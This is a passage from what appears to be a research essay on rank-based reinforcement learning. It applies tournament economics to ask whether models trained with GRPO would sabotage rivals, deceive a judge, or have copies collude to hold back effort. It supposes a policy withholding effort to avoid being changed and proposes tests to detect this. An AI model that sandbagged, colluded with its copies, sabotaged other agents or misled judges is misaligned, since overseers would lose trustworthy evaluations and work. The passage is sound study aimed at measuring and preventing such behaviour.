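Lazear's main remedy, a narrower prize spread, may have no effect here. Because GRPO rescales each group's rewards, halving every reward leaves the updates unchanged. Without the rescaling, smaller rewards would weaken the incentive for good work as well as for sabotage. Separate workspaces or a penalty for interference should help more, because they reduce the gain from sabotage without reducing the gain from better work.

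Developers could also reward a group of agents for their joint result, which removes the benefit of beating one another. However, Fleckinger and colleagues point out that each member can then rely on the others to do the work. *Equal Pay for Unequal Work* (Bose, Pal and Sappington, 2008) shows that sabotage can occur even in a team that succeeds or fails together. In their model, if the employer decides how to divide the reward only after seeing who has become more productive, each member gains by making a teammate less productive. Promising equal shares in advance removes this motive, and the members then help each other as much as they can.

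The human experiments show which arrangements make sabotage profitable, but they are a poor guide to how often models would sabotage each other. Some students harmed others when they had nothing to gain, perhaps out of irritation or rivalry, which models may not share. *Moloch's Bargain* is more relevant because it trained models to win over an audience, and misleading messages usually became more common. But neither message in a pair could change the other, so the models were deceiving the judge rather than sabotaging a rival.

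### Could copies of one model hold back together?

Unlike fruit pickers, samples from one policy don't need to communicate to collude, because if the policy tends to hold back on some kind of task, every sample shares that tendency.

But a sample that breaks ranks wins, and its behavior then spreads as the habit of checking answers did in the earlier example. Suppose 99 percent of responses hold back, 1 percent do not, and a full effort beats a half-hearted one 90 percent of the time. Under the same selection rule, full effort would spread as follows:

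| Round | Share of responses with full effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 7 | 45% |
| 10 | 94% |

GRPO rewards deviation from collusion especially strongly. If one response in a group of eight earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, its advantage is 2.65, while each of the others gets −0.38. Even if only 1 percent of responses deviated, a training step with 2,048 responses would include about 20 that did.

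When one human colluder defects, the others can punish them by working hard in the next contest. Separately sampled responses can't do this, because they can't see that another response has defected and have no later contest in which to retaliate. The update instead reinforces the defection by making the whole policy more like the response that defected.

Collusion also gains the policy very little. Workers who agree to do nothing keep their prizes without the effort. In a GRPO group, however, the average advantage is zero whether the responses are all excellent or all low-effort, even if developers reward short answers. A policy would therefore need a motive from outside the contest, such as avoiding changes to itself, and would have to hold back so consistently that it almost never produced a full-effort response.

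A lack of variety in the starting model's responses could produce what looks like collusion, without any motive to collude. If the model never makes a full effort on some task, training has nothing better to reinforce.

Training results give indirect evidence against widespread holding back. ArenaRL's travel-planning agent competed with its own samples and still improved greatly against outside models, which would not have happened if the samples had all settled into holding back. The agent may still have fallen short of its best. The knockout runs in Tournament-GRPO are harder to interpret. One version got worse on the benchmark while its tournament points stayed constant. Collusion would produce this pattern, but so could chance or a misled judge.

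A more direct test could borrow the method that Højmark and colleagues used to study reward-seeking. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents stating that judges compare its answers with those of other copies, and a second copy on documents stating that judges compare its answers with a fixed set. Copies that all hold back can keep their ranking against each other, but not against fixed answers. If the first model did worse work than the second on the same tasks, that would be evidence of deliberate collusion.

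Agents that work side by side for long periods would have more opportunity to collude, because they could see each other's work, remember who had broken an agreement, and respond the next time they met. The theory predicts that collusion can last under these conditions, and the pickers held back only when they could watch each other. If developers reward such agents by rank, they should also measure the group's total output against a fixed standard, as the farm's managers did when they noticed that too little fruit was coming in.
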